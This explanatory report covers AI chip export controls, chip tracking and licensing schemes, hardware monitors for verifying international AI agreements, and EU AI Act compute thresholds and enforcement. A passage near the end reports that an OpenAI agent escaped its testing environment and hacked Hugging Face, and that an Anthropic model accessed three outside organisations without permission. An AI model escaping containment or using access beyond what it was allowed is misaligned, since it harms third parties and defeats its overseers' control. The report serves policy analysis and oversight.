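Support for the Chip Security Act grew with each smuggling scandal. In March 2026, prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the act a week later. The vote was 42 to 0, according to *Chip Security Act*, a page on the legislation tracker wtfvote.us.

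According to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026), the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill by mid-October. Negotiators then had to merge the two. On 3 December, Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). This gave the sponsors the last approval they needed. House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include three chip bills with only slight changes, according to unnamed people familiar with the talks cited in *Congress Moves to Tighten Limits on AI Chip Sales to China* (2026), from the Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah.

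In its final form, the Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes two related bills. The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales to China of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act would restrict exports of the machines that make advanced chips.

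On 5 December, neither house had voted on the package and the negotiators had not published it, so outsiders could not check whether the kill-switch clause had survived or how it was worded. Passage looked likely. Before Scott's approval became known, Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, had told Marketplace (*The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*, 2026) that there was up to a 65% chance that at least a couple of the pending chip measures would pass. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution expected President Trump to sign almost anything in the defence bill because Trump wanted its military spending.

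### Whether chipmakers can do it safely

Sponsors present the act as a way to enforce rules that already exist. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said that a country exporting advanced AI chips needs confidence that they will not reach the Chinese military, according to the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026). The CAIS Action Fund also supports the act. The first bill included an argument that should appeal to exporters, that the government might allow larger and faster shipments to friendly countries if it could detect smuggling. The June amendment likewise directs Commerce to recommend looser export rules where chips carry the new mechanisms.

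The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster, a physicist by training, says that in technical discussions, Nvidia representatives' reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this", though they never put anything in writing. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) summarises his account, which he gave in a November interview with MIT Technology Review. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

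Foster has an interest in the answer, and it is easy to read too much into a spoken remark. But Nvidia's behaviour fits his account, since the company announced its Fleet Intelligence requirement less than three weeks after the interview. The trade group may have had a harder problem in mind, such as a check that works on every chip and that a smuggler with a laboratory couldn't defeat. Congress hasn't insisted on such a check. The committee text accepted inspections, which US officials already carry out at foreign sites, so it is hard to see how the mandate as a whole could be infeasible.

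The security objection is stronger. Any function that responds to outsiders gives attackers something to probe, and the bill requires Commerce to study whether new mechanisms would introduce "new vulnerabilities" into the chips. The danger depends heavily on what the function can do. An attacker who broke a ping system might learn where chips were or fake their locations, and one who stole the government's record would know where American AI hardware was located abroad. An attacker who took control of a kill switch could shut down users' computers, including those at hospitals and banks. Many critics argue as if the act mandated a kill switch, but the drafts since July 2025 mandate at most a ping system and a record of chip locations.

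### China and the H20

On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip designed for Chinese customers to comply with American export limits. The United States had blocked H20 sales in April and agreed in July to let them resume. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips and said American AI experts had described Nvidia's location-tracking and remote-shutdown technology as mature. It told Nvidia to explain the alleged "backdoor" risks and submit supporting documents, but published no evidence that the H20 contained either function.

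Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors that would let anyone control them remotely. On 5 August, its chief security officer, David Reber, went further in a company blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.*, writing that Nvidia's chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". Reber addressed Washington as much as Beijing. He called such functions a gift to hackers and recalled the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US government promoted in 1993 and for which it would have held spare keys. Researchers found flaws in the design, and the project failed.

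Some had compared a kill switch to the feature that lets owners find or erase a lost phone. Reber rejected the comparison because phone owners choose to use that feature and control it themselves. Nvidia could defend Fleet Intelligence on the same ground while it was optional, but the November 2026 requirement weakens that defence.

The summons came sixteen days after the July draft with the kill-switch clause. The bill's official text, however, was still the May version, which included a study of ways to modify smuggled chips, so Beijing had some basis for suspecting American intentions, if not for its suspicions about the H20. Even a clause already in force would probably have done little to reassure Beijing. A Chinese official has no reason to trust a limit that the US Congress can repeal, particularly one that only says what the law does not require.

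Beijing may also have been motivated by its desire for Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips. In the following weeks, officials reportedly urged companies to avoid the H20, and a security scare was useful for that purpose whether or not anyone believed it. Whether the fear was sincere matters little in practice to an agreement, because the American debate about tracking had given China a plausible reason to refuse the hardware. The threat of American location checks can therefore reduce what they are able to monitor, because they would not cover Chinese developers who switch to domestic chips.

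Nvidia also had no easy way to prove its innocence. The H20 has tens of billions of transistors, and even if Chinese engineers had examined all of them, Nvidia could have changed the chip's behaviour later with a firmware update. Counting chips in a data centre avoids this problem because it gives nobody the power to turn them off. Where two governments distrust each other, the slower and more expensive methods that the act allows, inspections and inventories, may be easier to agree on than pings. If an agreement does need a device on the chip, both sides will want to examine its design and control its updates. China has shown little sign of accepting American tracking on any terms. When American legislators moved to add the three chip bills to the defence bill in July 2026, Beijing called them a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global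 supply chains*).

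## Chips that need a licence to run, and monitors that only watch

Legislators disowned kill switches in the Chip Security Act, but engineers have published several designs for them. In the most developed designs, the chip stops by itself after a while unless someone with the right cryptographic key allows it to continue. Some of the same engineers have designed monitors that report on a chip but cannot stop it. One of their devices could do either job, depending on its software.

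### How a chip checks its licence

Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, proposed offline licensing for AI chips in January 2024. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how the parts fit together. The scheme uses a pair of keys. Only the holder of the private key can sign a licence, but anyone with the public key can check the signature.

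1. The manufacturer gives each chip a permanent identity number and stores the licence issuer's public key in protected memory. The issuer keeps the private key.
2. The issuer writes a licence, a short digital message that names one chip, carries a serial number and grants a fixed amount of computation. The issuer then signs it with the private key.
3. The owner loads the licence onto the chip. It can arrive by any route, even on a memory stick, because the chip needs no live connection to the issuer.
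4. The chip checks the signature against the stored public key. It also checks that the licence names this chip and has a higher serial number than the last one, so that each licence works only once.
5. A counter on the chip, called the meter, subtracts the work the chip does from the allowance.
6. When the allowance runs out, the chip shuts down or slows until the owner loads a new licence. In RAND's version, as Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, describes it, the chip drops to 1% of its normal performance.

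A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the speed of an H100, can do about 2.6 × 10²¹ operations in 30 days (about 2.6 million seconds). If a licence grants that amount, an owner who runs the chip constantly at full speed must renew the licence every 30 days. A chip that sits idle half the time would need a new licence only every 60 days, because the licence limits the number of operations rather than the number of days.

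The issuer can choose a smaller allowance. A licence for 8.6 × 10¹⁹ operations would last the same chip one day, which would give the issuer tighter control but require the owner to renew far more often. O'Gara and colleagues leave the right size an open question.

Licensing also gives the issuer a crude form of compute accounting. An issuer who grants monthly licences to 10,000 such chips knows, without learning what anyone computed, that together they can do at most 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations in the month.

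The idea has a commercial precedent in Intel On Demand, which lets customers buy a licence to unlock functions on some Intel processors. In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, Petrie (2024) argued that manufacturers could deliver a minimal version for AI chips by firmware update, perhaps within a year. The chips would need three fairly common features: a check that firmware is genuine, a block on reinstalling older firmware, and secure memory that keeps its contents when the power is off.

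### Why stopping becomes the default

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) argues that the only reliable way to switch off a chip remotely is to have it run on an expiring licence and decline to renew it. A shutdown command would be unreliable because the chip's owner controls what information reaches the chip and could block it, whereas a licence expires without any message being sent.

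To close a data centre today, officials need an order and somebody to carry it out, and the owner may be able to keep the machines running while a court hears the case. With expiring licences, the machines stop if the licence isn't renewed, and they stay off while the owner waits for the hearing. The issuer doesn't have to prove anything or even make a decision, so a dispute over fees or a failure in the issuing office could idle a data centre as surely as a finding that its owner had broken the law.

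A legislature could require the issuer to renew every licence unless a judge allowed it to refuse. That would help, but the chip would still stop if the issuer broke the rule and withheld a renewal.

The size of the allowance also determines how quickly the chips would stop if licences were no longer renewed. Suppose a country's chips run at full speed on monthly licences that expire on different days. If the issuer stopped renewing them, about half the chips would still be running after 15 days, leaving some time for an appeal or a change of mind. With daily licences, nearly all would stop by the next day.

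### A lock in thousands of places

A lock in one place on the chip gives an attacker a single target. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) therefore proposes spreading thousands of tiny licence checkers, called security blocks, across the chip. Each block controls a small but necessary operation, such as addition or data routing, and the chip produces faulty results if blocks stop working. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors. An H100 has 80 billion, so even 10,000 blocks would use only about 0.5% of them.

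Each block starts with an allowance of zero when the chip powers up. It generates a random number, which the owner passes to the issuer, and the issuer signs a licence that works only for that number. The block checks the signature, raises its allowance and subtracts one for each operation it permits. When the allowance reaches zero, the block halts the operation it controls. Because each licence requires a new random number, the owner cannot stockpile licences for later use. A chip that loses power also needs new licences before it can do useful work again.

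Petrie's calculations assume about two licences per block per day. For a million chips with a thousand blocks each, that makes two billion licences a day, so the issuer would have to sign them automatically. Changing a setting on the issuer's computers might then be enough to halt every chip. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that a network failure doesn't stop honest users. Petrie also suggests keeping backup copies of the keys in several places, because the chips would be permanently useless if every copy were lost.

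The manufacturer would build the public key into the circuit. Nobody could replace it on a finished chip, which is good for security but also means that whoever holds the private key controls the chip for as long as it lasts. If a government agency held the private key, the next government would inherit it. Petrie treats the choice of issuer as out of scope, but mentions national regulators and the members of an international agreement as possibilities.

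The paper also suggests that later versions could permit computation only for particular model weights or approved workloads. This would give the licence issuer much more selective control than turning a chip on or off. The issuer could let a data centre run one company's model but not a rival's, and most of the centre's customers might never notice.

### FlexHEG, a monitor that could become a gate

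The most ambitious proposal is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. The researcher David Dalrymple had the original idea and developed it with three colleagues in a 2024 interim report. The British research agency ARIA commissioned three longer reports, which followed in April 2025. In the design, a sealed enclosure holds the AI chip and a "guarantee processor" that handles everything entering or leaving the chip. If someone tampers with the enclosure, the device erases its secret keys.

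The guarantee processor can sign receipts for the chip's work. Suppose three groups of chips contribute 2 × 10²⁴, 3 × 10²⁴ and 4 × 10²⁴ operations to training one model. The guarantee processors combine the three receipts into a total of 9 × 10²⁴, then produce a final receipt confirming only that the total is below 10²⁵. The developer can show this final receipt to a rival government without revealing the exact figure, the data or the design of the model.

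*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of agreement that could use the device. In a verification-based agreement, states use receipts to show that they are complying. The hardware does not prevent violations, and other states respond to them politically, most likely by dropping their own restraint. In a ruleset-based agreement, the chips themselves enforce the rules. For example, they might block any training run above a certain size unless the model had passed safety tests.

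Dalrymple originally wanted the chips themselves to enforce the rules, partly to protect privacy. Such a chip would not have to report to anybody, and no authority would need to know who owned it or where it was. The rules would also prevent any later update from making the chip report on its owner.

The 2025 reports dropped much of this for the first generations of the device. Petrie and colleagues point out that a chip cannot observe malicious intent and that nobody can yet define safety precisely enough for a chip to test it. Early devices would also need inspections, which require a register of owners and locations. Limits on future rules looked too hard to build, and the people who control the rules might not accept them anyway. Petrie and colleagues concluded that the best way to keep the spirit of the original idea was to use the devices mainly for verification and not force owners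 to install updates.

A FlexHEG built for verification still has a processor between the chip and the outside world, and Petrie and colleagues write that a device able to check a claim privately could probably enforce a rule about it as well. The difference is in the firmware, which is why the advice about updates matters. If a government can force updates, it can make a monitor block the chip without changing the hardware, so such a monitor has latent enforcement capacity.

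If owners can decline updates, the government must first persuade or compel each of them to accept one. Aarne and Petrie describe a version of this as a "ratchet", since owners would accept only updates that gave them more options. But nobody could make an owner fix a security flaw. The ability to decline updates is still a stronger safeguard than a promise of good conduct, because it limits what a later government can do to chips already in place.

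### What the designers say about abuse

Aarne and Petrie accept that a global system for controlling compute "would have significant potential for abuse in many ways." But they argue that a device used for verification-based agreements adds no direct power to restrict anyone. The user always knows what a check would disclose and can refuse it, for instance if the demand is illegal. Petrie and colleagues add that a device without enforcement functions gives states no new coercive power, and that determined states can already carry out comprehensive surveillance.

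This is right about the hardware but too reassuring about the law. A government that can fine a company for refusing a check can obtain the information, and may then use it to decide whom to punish by other means. The monitor makes that easier, but it doesn't let officials stop a computation remotely, and a company that preferred the fine could keep working.

For devices that do enforce rules, the authors suggest several protections:

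- Manufacturers would put enforcement functions only on specialised AI chips, not on personal devices.
- Several states would have to approve any change of rules.
- Where chips need operating licences, a licence from any one of several major states might be enough.
- A "baseline ruleset" would always allow some computation, such as work on small clusters or with models already approved as safe.

The baseline would limit the damage from a wrongful halt more than the others would, because a hospital could keep running an approved model whatever the governments did. It is also among the hardest to build, and the authors expect early versions of the device to lack it. Nobody could reliably correct a mistake in a rule meant to be permanent.

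### How many governments must agree

The protection that designers mention most often is to divide control of the keys. Suppose *n* governments each hold one, and a chip accepts a licence only if at least *k* of them have signed it. If some refuse, the rest can still issue the licence as long as *k* remain. Refusals therefore block it once fewer than *k* governments are left, which takes *n* − *k* + 1 of them. (Aarne and Petrie give the figure as *n* − *k*, which is one too few: with 3 of 5, two refusals still leave the three signatures required.)

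| Rule for an operating licence | Signatures needed to let a chip run | Refusals needed to stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 |

Of these last two rules, 3 of 5 protects better against a wrongful halt, because even two hostile governments acting together can't stop a chip. The 5 of 5 rule protects better against a wrongful permission, because all five governments would have to approve a dangerous training run, but it also lets any one of them idle every chip in the system. Someone who mainly fears reckless AI development should prefer 5 of 5, and someone who mainly fears the regulator should prefer 3 of 5 or even 1 of 5.

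The two numbers in each row always add up to *n* + 1, so for a given number of governments, raising *k* makes a wrongful permission harder and a wrongful halt easier by the same amount. The counts are also accurate only if the governments decide independently. If three of the five are close allies who follow one capital, that capital can both permit and halt under 3 of 5, whatever the other two governments do.

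The threshold has the opposite effect when governments vote on a new restriction instead of a licence. Each signature then helps impose a limit, so requiring all five signatures protects users against wrongful restrictions. Aarne and Petrie prefer this arrangement for rule changes, and they expect major states to insist on a veto anyway. But they also want each set of rules to expire after perhaps three months, so that every chip moves to the latest version. If the governments then failed to agree on new rules, all the chips would lock.

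Their remedy is two thresholds. All the governments must sign a change, but a smaller number, such as a majority, can extend the existing rules. Among three governments, an extension would then need two signatures, so two governments could still refuse together and threaten a shutdown to pressure the third. If a single signature were enough, that threat would largely disappear, but one government could secretly keep its own chips on old rules after agreeing to stricter ones.

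Sharing the keys moves latent enforcement capacity from one government to a coalition. This is an improvement for anyone worried about a single leader controlling that capacity. It offers less to a country without a key, because its data centres would still depend on other countries' decisions.

### Six ways to check, and what they can stop

A verifier can do a lot without any such power. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) draws on 18 expert interviews to describe six "layers" of verification for rules on AI work that uses thousands of chips for months. Each layer is a largely separate way of finding out whether a state is complying, so a state that defeats one could still be caught by the others.

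| Layer | Evidence it provides | Power to stop a chip | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | Signed records of the chip's work | Only if designers add a lock | Rivals may not trust the chip's designer or maker |
| Network taps | Samples of data passing between chips | None | The strongest versions need redesigned equipment |
| Physical sensors | Readings such as power use | None | Readings are imprecise |
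| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | None | Violators may use few, loyal people |
| Interviews | Answers from staff | None | Staff may lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | Information from spies, hacking and intercepted signals | None | Other countries cannot easily confirm it |

The layers check whether the developer did the computation it declared, whether that computation complied with the rules, whether the declared data centres were also used for anything undeclared, and whether the state has any undeclared data centres or clusters.

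A verifier can answer the first three questions without being able to stop anything. Inspectors could repeat random pieces of a training run on secure computers and check whether the results nearly match. They could then compare a data centre's power use with the declared work. If the declared work explains only 60% of the power, they have a reason to ask about the rest. Unlike a FlexHEG, a network tap that copies data for later analysis does not need to be able to block it.

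People provide evidence too. The paper on GPT-4 listed 287 contributors, not counting Microsoft's staff, and a state hiding a project of that size would have to trust nearly everyone working on it. Baker and colleagues warn that this evidence will weaken as AI automates engineers' work, though some people would still have to build and maintain the data centres.

The fourth question is harder because sensors give an inspector no information about a building the inspector doesn't know exists. Locks help most here, since chips that need a licence are of little use in a secret data centre. Baker and colleagues call such hardware "compliance-locked" and describe versions for the chip and for the server that holds it.

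Without locks, the main technical alternative is to track chips from the factory to the scrapyard, checking the locations and owners of random samples along the way. Each of the scheme's three technical layers has its own method for finding or disabling hidden clusters, and two of those methods are locks. A verifier who gave up both would have one technical method left, supported by whistleblowers, interviews and spies. That loss is considerable but smaller than it first appears, because somebody would have to track down the chips already sold without locks in either case.

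Baker and colleagues also describe an arrangement between a lock and a monitor, which they call "visibility but not veto power." Chips would need licences to run, and a small group of chips belonging to the inspected state would issue them. The foreign government could watch all communication with that group, so it would know about every licence, including any issued to a secret data centre. This answers the sceptics' concern better than shared keys do, because the foreign government could not refuse a licence and so could not switch off an honest data centre.

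### What else is lost without a lock

A lock can also prevent a violation that a monitor would only detect. This matters when the violators are terrorists, who may not care about punishment, or when a violation could do its damage before anyone responded. In 2025, Aarne and Petrie considered the second case for agreements between states. If inspectors received nearly continuous reports, a cheating state would have to gain a decisive advantage within perhaps hours, which they did not find particularly plausible.

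They think an agreement based on verification would probably be more stable than one in which chips enforce the rules. Under verification, if one state cheats and the others find out, they can abandon their own restraint at once. If chips enforce the rules, a cheating state might spend years secretly learning to unlock its chips while everyone else's stay locked. It could then refuse to sign any update that would unlock the others. Some governments might reject the arrangement for fear of this.

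Their simple model of two rival powers supports the point that an agreement can last without automatic enforcement. It assumes that each side values winning the AI race at no more than one and a half times the present balance, and that the first to defect has at most a 75% chance of winning. On those assumptions, a 10% chance that an uncontrolled race ends in catastrophe could be enough to keep both sides in the agreement. The numbers are illustrative, and a government that thought the risk was 1% would see little reason to stay.

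Monitors also need less robust engineering than locks. An attack on a monitor fails if it leaves marks that an inspector can find, since the other states can then respond, whereas a lock has to keep working during the attack. Baker and colleagues therefore require security features for verification to be at least "tamper-evident", meaning that nobody can disable them unnoticed, and reserve the harder standard of "tamper-proof" for compliance-locked chips.

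### What could be built now

In April 2026, Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, classified 20 proposed mechanisms by readiness as "currently deployable", "near-term", "requires R&D" or "speculative".

Physical inspection is the only method in Ansari's verification category that can already be deployed. Several monitoring methods can be too, including checks of cloud companies' billing records and, for coarse detection, power readings. Chip registers and software-based location checks are near-term. On-chip metering, FlexHEG receipts, hardware off-switches and remote disablement still require research. Control of training runs by several parties' cryptographic keys is speculative, with no prototype and no settled way to choose the key holders or deal with one who doesn't respond.

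Shared control is the least mature part of the design, although the usual defence of licensed chips is that many governments would share the keys. A crude licence controlled by one issuer could come much sooner, if Petrie was right in 2024 that firmware could provide it within a year. This order should worry a sceptic, because a government that felt an urgent need for off-switches might install the single-key version first and promise to share control later.

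The secure versions will take longer. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip controls. According to Ansari, the report allowed another four years for the new chips to spread widely, for a total of five and a half to eight years. Baker and colleagues doubt that the security features in current chips are robust. They estimate that replacing 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion, which gives a rough idea of the expense if a design flaw were found after deployment.

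Cloud companies routinely suspend customers' accounts, and Ansari rates this power as currently deployable. A government with authority over those companies therefore already has a way to stop much of the AI work in its territory. Licensed chips would extend its reach to chips that private owners run themselves and to chips abroad.

### Vipra's objection and the replies

Vipra, in *The threat of on-chip AI hardware controls*, argues that governments and companies should not build such controls at all. The first objection is function creep. Police may introduce facial recognition to find missing children and end up using it for mass surveillance. Vipra expects the use of hardware controls to expand in the same way, until governments can monitor or shut down any computing they find inconvenient. A state might even use them against ordinary businesses that compete with those it favours.

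This prediction can't be tested yet, because no government has required licences of this kind for AI chips. Of the published designs, FlexHEG moved towards verification between 2024 and 2025, while Petrie's off-switch became stronger and harder to remove. But Vipra's argument doesn't depend on the designers' intentions. CNAS recommended building the features into all export-controlled data-centre chips, and wrote that once the government had mandated them, "they need not be used immediately". The features would allow a rapid response to later dangers. Supporters see this as prudent preparation, but it is also almost exactly what sceptics mean when they warn that the capacity will come before the rule.

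CNAS responds to fears of surveillance by saying that its proposal needs neither secret monitoring nor back doors. A user would make a claim about a chip's work, and secure hardware would let a regulator check the claim without seeing the sensitive data. Licensing would be a separate function, useful when a buyer had broken export rules or refused a legally required check. This answers the objection to secret access better than the objection to control, since even a completely public licence requirement can give the issuer power over the chip's owner.

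Vipra's second concern is ownership. Someone who buys a chip with a temporary licence depends on the seller or a government for permission to keep using it, much as buyers of digital films and books depend on the company that sold them. In a market with few chipmakers, this dependence could also help established firms keep out new ones. The designers have said less about this concern. A baseline ruleset would help small users, but a new company trying to train a leading model would still need permission.

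The third concern is American power. The United States could impose the controls on much of the world by making them a condition of export, and other countries couldn't be sure that the United States wasn't also making unrestricted chips for itself or keeping secret access to theirs. Vipra argues that governments need some trust before they can make an agreement, and that hardware imposed by one government will not create that trust.

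To address the problem of trust, Aarne and Petrie propose an open design that rival states would develop or examine together. Inspectors from each side would watch the factories and take apart a random sample of finished devices. If they sampled one device in a thousand, they would have a 63% chance of picking at least one from a batch of 1,000 altered devices, and other checks would add to that. Rival blocs could also build separate guarantee processors into the same device and require their results to match.

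These measures would answer much of Vipra's objection if governments adopted them. But they are meant for hardware that rivals have agreed to build together, whereas CNAS proposed to begin with an American executive order and access to export markets. The Commerce Department could take that route sooner by attaching conditions to export licences, and the Chip Security Act's clause on kill switches would probably not prevent it.

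Vipra also expects the controls to backfire by giving China and other countries more reason to build chips that Washington cannot switch off. Companies and universities that continued to buy American chips would still have to keep renewing their licences.

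## Compute thresholds in European and US rules

Existing laws that use a compute threshold rely on developers to measure how much compute they use, whereas licensed chips would measure it directly. The European Union has set such a threshold in the same law that lets officials order a model off the market. The United States set one in 2023 and abandoned it within fifteen months.

### Two ways to estimate training compute

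One estimate starts from the model. Engineers call a model's weights its parameters, and they split the training text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, the model does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. Hence the usual rule:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

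Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3.1, a 405-billion-parameter model released in 2024, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The rule gives 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³), or about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Some newer models use only a fraction of their parameters on each token, and for those the rule counts only the parameters used.

The other estimate starts from the hardware:

training FLOP ≈ chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

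Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips reach in practice, since they spend time waiting for data and for each other. At 40% utilisation, an H100's peak of about 10¹⁵ operations a second comes down to 4 × 10¹⁴. Suppose a developer wants to do 10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 such chips:

1. Together the chips do 10⁵ × (4 × 10¹⁴) = 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second.
2. The run therefore takes 10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁹) = 2.5 million seconds.
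3. A day has 86,400 seconds, so the run takes about 29 days.

The same cluster would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in just under three days.

The two methods can be checked against each other. Meta reported using 30.84 million chip-hours for the largest Llama 3.1, at roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per chip. That comes to 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 17% more than the first method gives. Some gap is normal, because chip-hours can include failed or repeated work that the formula leaves out.

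Outsiders can use the hardware method of compute accounting, whereas the first method requires the developer to disclose the model's size and data. An inspector who knows how many chips a building holds can calculate an upper limit on what anyone could have trained there, but can't tell from that limit whether the chips trained one large model or twenty small ones.

Regulators also have to decide which computation counts toward a threshold. *Recital 111*, part of the explanatory preamble to the EU's AI Act, includes all computation meant to improve a model before deployment, such as pre-training (the main run on a huge body of text), fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data. A developer who reported only pre-training could therefore understate the total.

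### From a count to a power in the AI Act

The AI Act, which became law in 2024, sets duties for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, and the heaviest apply to those with "systemic risk". A model falls into this class if it has "high impact capabilities", which Article 51 presumes once its training has used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The EU amended the Act in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which Parliament approved on 16 June, according to the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a REGULATION OF THE EUROPEAN PARLIAMENT AND OF THE COUNCIL* (2026). The amendments did not change the threshold, and the European Commission's *Article 51* still lists it as 10²⁵ FLOP as of 27 July 2026.

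A developer must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will. *Recital 112*, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, explains that developers can know this early because training takes a lot of planning and they allocate the computers in advance. A company that books 100,000 chips for a month knows before the first day that the run will pass 10²⁵ FLOP, so the Commission could hear about the model weeks before it exists.

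Under guidelines the Commission published in July 2025, a developer can challenge the presumption by trying to show from a model's capabilities that it poses no systemic risk despite its compute count (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). If the developer does not notify the Commission about a model, the Commission can still classify it as posing systemic risk (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 52 AI Act Procedure*).

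*Article 88* gives the Commission sole power to enforce these rules, and the Commission acts through its AI Office. Its powers rise in steps.

| Article | What it provides | Known use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | The Commission can demand documents and information | Yes, from 24 August 2026 |
| 92 | The AI Office can evaluate a model, with access to its source code | None announced |
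| 93 | The Commission can request compliance, mitigation, restriction, withdrawal or recall | None announced |
| 101 | The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None announced |

Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls the first of these powers the foundation of the rest, because the AI Office can't judge compliance without reliable information. The office can conduct an evaluation if the answers are insufficient or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. According to ai-act-law.eu, it may appoint independent experts to do the work.

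Article 93 is the strongest of these provisions. According to the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission may ask for mitigation only when an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. The clause on restriction, withdrawal and recall is subject only to the general condition that the measure be "necessary and appropriate", and it does not mention the compute threshold. As worded, it would let the Commission seek the withdrawal of a general-purpose model trained with far less than 10²⁵ FLOP.

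The article refers to requests, but a developer that ignores one faces a fine. The Act gives the Commission no technical means of stopping a model. A company with a turnover of €20 billion would risk a fine of up to €600 million, which it could pay while it fought the case in court. It could also leave the European market and keep training and selling elsewhere. A recall would do little about existing copies of a model whose weights anyone can download.

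### How far the Commission has gone

Developers had to comply with the rules from August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Three weeks after that date, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. They went to dozens of companies, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026). Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk also received questions about their special duties.

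Over the summer, an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations without permission. Both companies voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office. The office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report relayed by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. By late November, the office had asked for every case in which a model had broken out of containment, as the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* confirms.

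On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". This is only a threat so far, but Cornelißen (2026) noted in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously raised a recall in connection with particular incidents.

Lawyers dispute whether the Commission could intervene against a model still in testing. Some argue that the Act's research exemption covers such testing. The Commission told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that the duties apply from the start of the main training run until the model is retired. Gianmarco Gori of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel replied that the Act is product legislation, built around placing something on the market. If Gori's reading prevails, the Commission might learn of a huge training run within two weeks and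 still be unable to intervene until the developer offered the model in Europe.

What the Commission knows about the industry also depends heavily on what developers choose to report. Soares writes that OpenAI failed to file a report the Act required about an incident in May. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises an open letter that several civil society groups sent to EU leaders in November. The groups complained that the most demanding duties rest on self-declaration. They wanted the EU to build its own capacity to check compute claims, and to follow its information requests with evaluations, removal from the market and fines. This would be a lot of work for the evaluation unit, which has 36 staff according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

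An independent check on compute would need some of the tools that other governments and companies are developing for different reasons. Chip registers and readings from Nvidia's software would help an auditor test a declared total. A European rule that now relies on paperwork could therefore create demand for hardware monitoring, although the Commission has not proposed any.

### Two American rules that did not last

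President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 set a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times Europe's. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³. Developers above either threshold had to tell the Commerce Department what training they were doing or planning, how they protected the model's weights and how the model had performed in safety tests. Owners of clusters with a theoretical peak of at least 10²⁰ operations a second had to report where the clusters were and how much computing power they had. The 100,000 H100s in the example above provide almost exactly 10²⁰ operations a second.

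The reports would have given officials early notice of the largest projects, but the order gave them no power to stop one. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the government demand information from industry. In September 2024, BIS proposed making the reports quarterly but never finalized the rule. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

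The reporting duty ended with the order, but another president could restore it as long as Congress keeps the underlying statute in force. Developers that sell in Europe have to count their training compute anyway, and they could send the same figures to Washington within days. California also used the 10²⁶ threshold in a September 2025 law that requires leading developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state.

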